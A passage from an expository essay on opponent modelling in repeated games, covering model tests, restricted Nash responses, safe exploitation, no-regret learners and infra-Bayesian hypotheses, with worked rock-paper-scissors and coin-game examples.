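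The results were worse for opponents who reacted to the agent. The test still usually accepted correct models, but it was inconsistent at rejecting wrong ones. It uses only the opponent's responses to what the agent actually does, so it can't find errors in the parts of the model that cover other actions. The language model that mistook tit-for-tat for constant defection had a similar problem, because its own retaliation hid the difference. When the agent chose its moves at random, the test rejected wrong models much more often, although it still had difficulty with opponents controlled by neural networks. Random moves cost money in a real game, and Albrecht and Stone warn that exploring can also change the opponent's behaviour in unintended ways.

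### Opponents who change late

The test is also weak against an opponent who behaves as expected for a long time and then changes. This follows from its formula, which averages the score over the first round, the first two rounds, the first three, and so on. Early moves count in nearly all of these averages and late moves in only a few. After t rounds, move number s has a weight of roughly

(1/t) ln(t/s).

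The last tenth of the moves together get about 0.5% of the weight.

Suppose an opponent shows heads 70% of the time for 9,000 rounds, as the model predicts, and then shows only tails. After 1,000 tails in a row, the score has typically fallen by about half a standard deviation, far too little to reject the model. By my calculation, rejecting it would take around 2,500 tails. A slow drift is hard to detect for the same reason, and an opponent who knows about the test can build up a good record on purpose.

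Albrecht and Stone describe agents that test only a window of recent moves. For example, an agent could check each block of 20 rounds and reject a model that predicts 70% heads if the block contains eight heads or fewer. A block of all tails would fail immediately. But a correct model also fails this check 0.5% of the time, which means two or three false alarms in 10,000 rounds. Shorter windows also make small errors harder to detect.

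Rejecting a model doesn't show an agent what is wrong with it. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest trying other hypotheses or switching to a maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed payoff. Albrecht and colleagues suggest adding a general learning method to the list of hypotheses. In their example, an agent always picks the opposite of its opponent's move, and any standard method would eventually learn the alternating pattern. The agent also needs to judge whether the error matters, because a false model can be good enough for the decision at hand.

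### When a wrong model is worse than none

Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, measured how accurate an opponent model has to be in a simple war game. Two sides send forces among eight to ten connected points on a map. One of the agents plans by making random changes to a sequence of up to four orders and keeping those that improve the predicted result. It can predict the enemy's moves with a script that attacks only with a ten-to-one advantage, or assume that the enemy issues no new orders.

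| Actual opponent | Win rate with the ten-to-one model | Win rate with no model |
|---|---|---|
| The modelled script | 57.0% | 53.2% |
| A script that attacks at three to one | 55.0% | 62.8% |
| A script that attacks at one to one | 65.4% | 67.4% |
| Average over all 13 agents in the tournament | 53.9% | 57.0% |

Each pair played 500 games, so small differences in single rows could be luck, but a larger experiment showed the same pattern. The model helped only against opponents who attacked at nine or ten to one. At lower ratios, the agent did better by assuming the enemy would sit still.

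Tree search was much less sensitive to a wrong opponent model. Against the ten-to-one script, it won 49.6% of games without a model and 51.8% to 56.8% with any of the scripted models, including quite inaccurate ones. Over the whole tournament, however, it did best when it assumed that its opponent also used tree search. Goodman and Lucas suspected that a wrong model does more harm to the other planner because that planner relies more on predictions several moves ahead. When they shortened its plans to a single order, a wrong model still hurt its performance, so this reliance explains at most part of the difference.

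*Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that did well even though all its opponent models were wrong. The agent walks through a room to one of two boxes, gaining 50 points in one and losing 50 in the other. An adversary tracks the agent's recent choices and puts the gain in the box the agent has chosen less often. An agent that ignored the adversary lost points. Another agent considered two kinds of adversary, both of which learn from rewards by Q-learning, and earned points even though the real adversary was neither kind.

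I think the main difference is how precise the model's predictions need to be. In the box game, the agent only has to predict which of two boxes will hold the prize, and an adversary that tries to avoid the agent's usual choice is fairly predictable whatever method it uses. In the war game, a plan can fail because an attack comes slightly earlier than expected.

Gallego and colleagues also found that an agent could fail to exploit its opponent if it expected a more sophisticated learner than the one it faced. Having the agent consider both the simpler and the more sophisticated learner fixed this. But their agent leaves its beliefs unchanged when none of its models predicts the opponent's move, so it ignores observations that could show that all its models are wrong.

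### A bet in rock-paper-scissors

An agent can also use a model without trusting it completely. Suppose the model predicts that the opponent plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. A win earns one point and a loss loses one. Choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability earns zero on average against any opponent. Always playing paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round if the model is right, but loses a point a round to an opponent who always plays scissors.

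The agent can compromise by playing paper with probability p and mixing equally the rest of the time. It then gains 0.25p if the model is right and loses p against constant scissors. If c is the chance of facing the scissors player, the bet pays when

(1 − c) × 0.25p > c × p,

or when c is below 20%. The size of p makes no difference to this limit, only to how much the agent stands to gain or lose.

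### Restricted Nash response

The agent can make this bet more efficiently by still playing rock a third of the time and moving weight from scissors to paper. If it moves all the weight from scissors, it plays paper two-thirds of the time. It then gains an average of 0.167 points a round if the model is right and loses an average of 0.333 against the worst opponent. The earlier method with p = 1/3 has the same worst case but gains only 0.083 if the model is right.

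Computing a restricted Nash response finds such bets automatically. As Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) explain in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, the agent imagines a game that begins with a hidden random draw, which determines whether it faces the modelled opponent or a rational one who knows what the agent believes. The restricted Nash response is the agent's equilibrium strategy in this game.

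| Strategy | Gain if the model is right | Worst-case loss | Best when the chance of the rational opponent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 | below 1/9 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 | between 1/9 and 1/3 |
| Equal mixing | 0 | 0 | above 1/3 |

It matters that the imagined opponent responds to the agent's strategy. If the agent assumed that a rational opponent would play each move with equal probability, paper would look best however unlikely the model was, because every move earns zero against such an opponent.

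Michael Johanson and colleagues showed that varying the probability produces the best available trade-offs between gain and exploitability. The agent still has to choose the probability, and the method doesn't estimate how likely the agent's model is to be wrong. In large games, an agent can also search only a few moves ahead and usually assumes rational play after that, so it misses any mistakes its opponent will make later. Milec and colleagues use the opponent model beyond that limit too, which more than doubled the agent's gains against opponents who made such late mistakes in poker and battleship.

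### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm found a way for an agent to exploit an opponent without letting its expected payoff fall below the value of the game. They had once conjectured that this was impossible, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, but disproved the conjecture in 2015. The agent keeps a running total of what its opponent has given away and uses only strategies whose exploitability does not exceed that total.

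Ordinary rock-paper-scissors offers no such opportunity. An opponent gives something away only by playing a strategy that is not a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. In this game the agent's only equilibrium strategy is to mix the three moves equally, and every move does equally well against that mix. An agent that followed the rule would therefore never favor paper, however clearly the opponent preferred rock.

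Suppose, though, that a player can also forfeit a round and give the other player one point. If the opponent forfeits once, the account holds one point, which the agent can risk by playing paper for a round. If the opponent plays scissors, the account drops to zero and the agent goes back to choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If the opponent plays rock, the account rises to two points.

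The account has to record what the agent's mixed strategy would earn on average against the opponent's move, not the actual result. An agent that mixes its moves equally and wins ten rounds in a row has won through luck, not its opponent's mistakes. Betting those winnings could break the guarantee.

The rule needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which poker programs don't have for the full game. Jeary and Turrini adapt it by using the worst-case payoff of the program's own strategy as the baseline. If that strategy could lose up to 0.1 points a round, the program counts any better result as a gift. This gives the program more chances to exploit its opponent, but it can guarantee only that it won't lose more than 0.1 points a round on average.

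### Learning without an opponent model

Some methods do without an opponent model and limit the agent's regret. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned with the best single action, played in every round against the same opposing moves. If the agent plays a₁, a₂ and so on, the opponent plays b₁, b₂ and so on, and u is the agent's payoff, its regret after T rounds is

max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ).

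A no-regret learner makes its average regret per round shrink towards zero against any opponent, including one who is trying to confuse it. Hedge, a standard method, plays each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of η times the action's total past payoff, where η is a small positive number. With n actions, payoffs that span a range of R, and a well-chosen η, its expected regret is at most

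R √(T ln n / 2).

In the coin game with one-dollar stakes, the opponent who alternates heads and tails wins about $5,000 over 10,000 rounds from the agent with two false hypotheses. Always guessing the same face would break even, so Hedge's expected loss over the same rounds is at most about $118.

Hedge can have a small regret and still do poorly. A player who spotted the alternation would win nearly $10,000, but Hedge's regret is measured only against guessing the same face every time. If a designer added the rule "guess the opposite of the last face" as a third option, Hedge would win at least about $9,850, but the designer would have to think of that rule first.

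Regret is also calculated as if the opponent's moves were fixed, although a real opponent may respond to what the agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma that Akata and colleagues used, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. Against an opponent who copies the agent's last move, an agent that always cooperates earns 8 points a round. But defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 10, so its regret is 2 points a round. A no-regret learner must therefore end up defecting almost always, and it earns about 5 points a round.

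### Steering a no-regret learner

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how much an opponent can earn if it knows how the learner works. Under mild assumptions, the opponent can always get at least its Stackelberg payoff, which is the most it could earn by announcing a strategy and letting the learner choose the best reply. If the learner has only two actions, the opponent can't get more than this.

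With three or more actions, it sometimes can, provided the learner is mean-based. Mean-based learners, such as Hedge, nearly always pick an action whose average payoff so far is close to the highest. In this invented game, each cell gives the learner's payoff, then the opponent's.

| Learner's action | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| B | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |
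| C | −1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The opponent wants to play right while the learner plays B. If the opponent announces that it will play right with probability r, the learner chooses B only when r is between 1/11 and 1/2. The opponent then earns 4r − 2, which is at most zero, so its Stackelberg payoff is zero.

Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far. The opponent plays left for 500 rounds. The learner settles on A, whose total reaches 50, while C's total falls to −500. The opponent then switches to right. A's total drops to zero within 50 rounds, and the learner moves to B. It stays there for the remaining 450 rounds because C's total takes that long to recover. The opponent earns 2 points in each of those rounds, or 900 in all.

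The learner finishes with zero points and no regret, since no single action played in every round would have earned more than zero. Swap regret, a stricter measure, detects the mistake. It compares each action with the best replacement for the rounds in which the learner used it. Here, playing C in the 450 rounds in which the learner played B would have earned 450 points. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't earn more than its Stackelberg payoff against a learner that also keeps swap regret low.

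To steer a learner, an opponent must know the learner's method and payoffs and work out a good plan. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) examine how hard it is to compute such a plan.

### Hypotheses that leave some behaviour open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, keeps hypotheses but makes them less specific. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a plan by its worst expected payoff across the set. A hypothesis about the alternating opponent could be "tails in every even round, and anything at all in odd rounds". An agent that believes this guesses tails in even rounds and at random in odd ones. It earns at least 50 cents a round on average against any opponent who plays tails in even rounds,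 whatever that opponent does in odd ones.

In rock-paper-scissors, a hypothesis might include every opponent who plays rock at least half the time. The best worst-case plan is to play rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds, the same mix as in the middle row of the restricted Nash table. If the opponent plays rock with probability r, this mix earns

r − 1/3

however the opponent divides the other moves. It therefore guarantees 0.167 points a round within the set. If the opponent really plays 50% rock and 25% each of the others, this caution costs 0.083 a round compared with always playing paper.

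*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options. Each option has a set of possible outcome distributions, which the agent doesn't know, and an adversary picks one from the set every round. For some natural classes of hypotheses, Kosoy proves a limit on how far the agent falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy extended such limits to a broader range of problems, including a simple form of reinforcement learning, but did not address how to compute the agent's choices efficiently.

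These results replace the grain of truth with a weaker condition, that at least one of the agent's sets contains the opponent's behaviour. An opponent outside every set can still beat the agent. In the example, one who never plays rock wins a third of a point per round. Designers can make the sets larger, but then the agent can guarantee less, and if a set contains every opponent, the agent's only option is to play each move with equal probability.

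### When the fallback does harm

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that doubts its model can fall back on an equilibrium strategy and give up only the extra profit it could have made by exploiting its opponent. Outside such games, the safest action for the agent may hurt others. The trading firms that withdrew on 6 May 2010 protected themselves, but their withdrawal contributed to sell orders reaching the penny quotes. A robot that stops in a crowd can also get in people's way.

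The danger is greater when many agents use the same alarm. Suppose ten dealers each run a test with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm in each period, and withdraw when it goes off. If they all run the same test on the same public trades, they will all withdraw together in one period out of 200, leaving nobody to trade with, whereas this would practically never happen if their alarms were independent. A hostile trader could also place a few strange orders to set off the alarm and drive competitors away.

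A dealer that doubts its model can instead trade smaller amounts and widen the gap between its buying and selling prices. It may still lose money to a counterpart it doesn't understand, but its other customers can keep trading.
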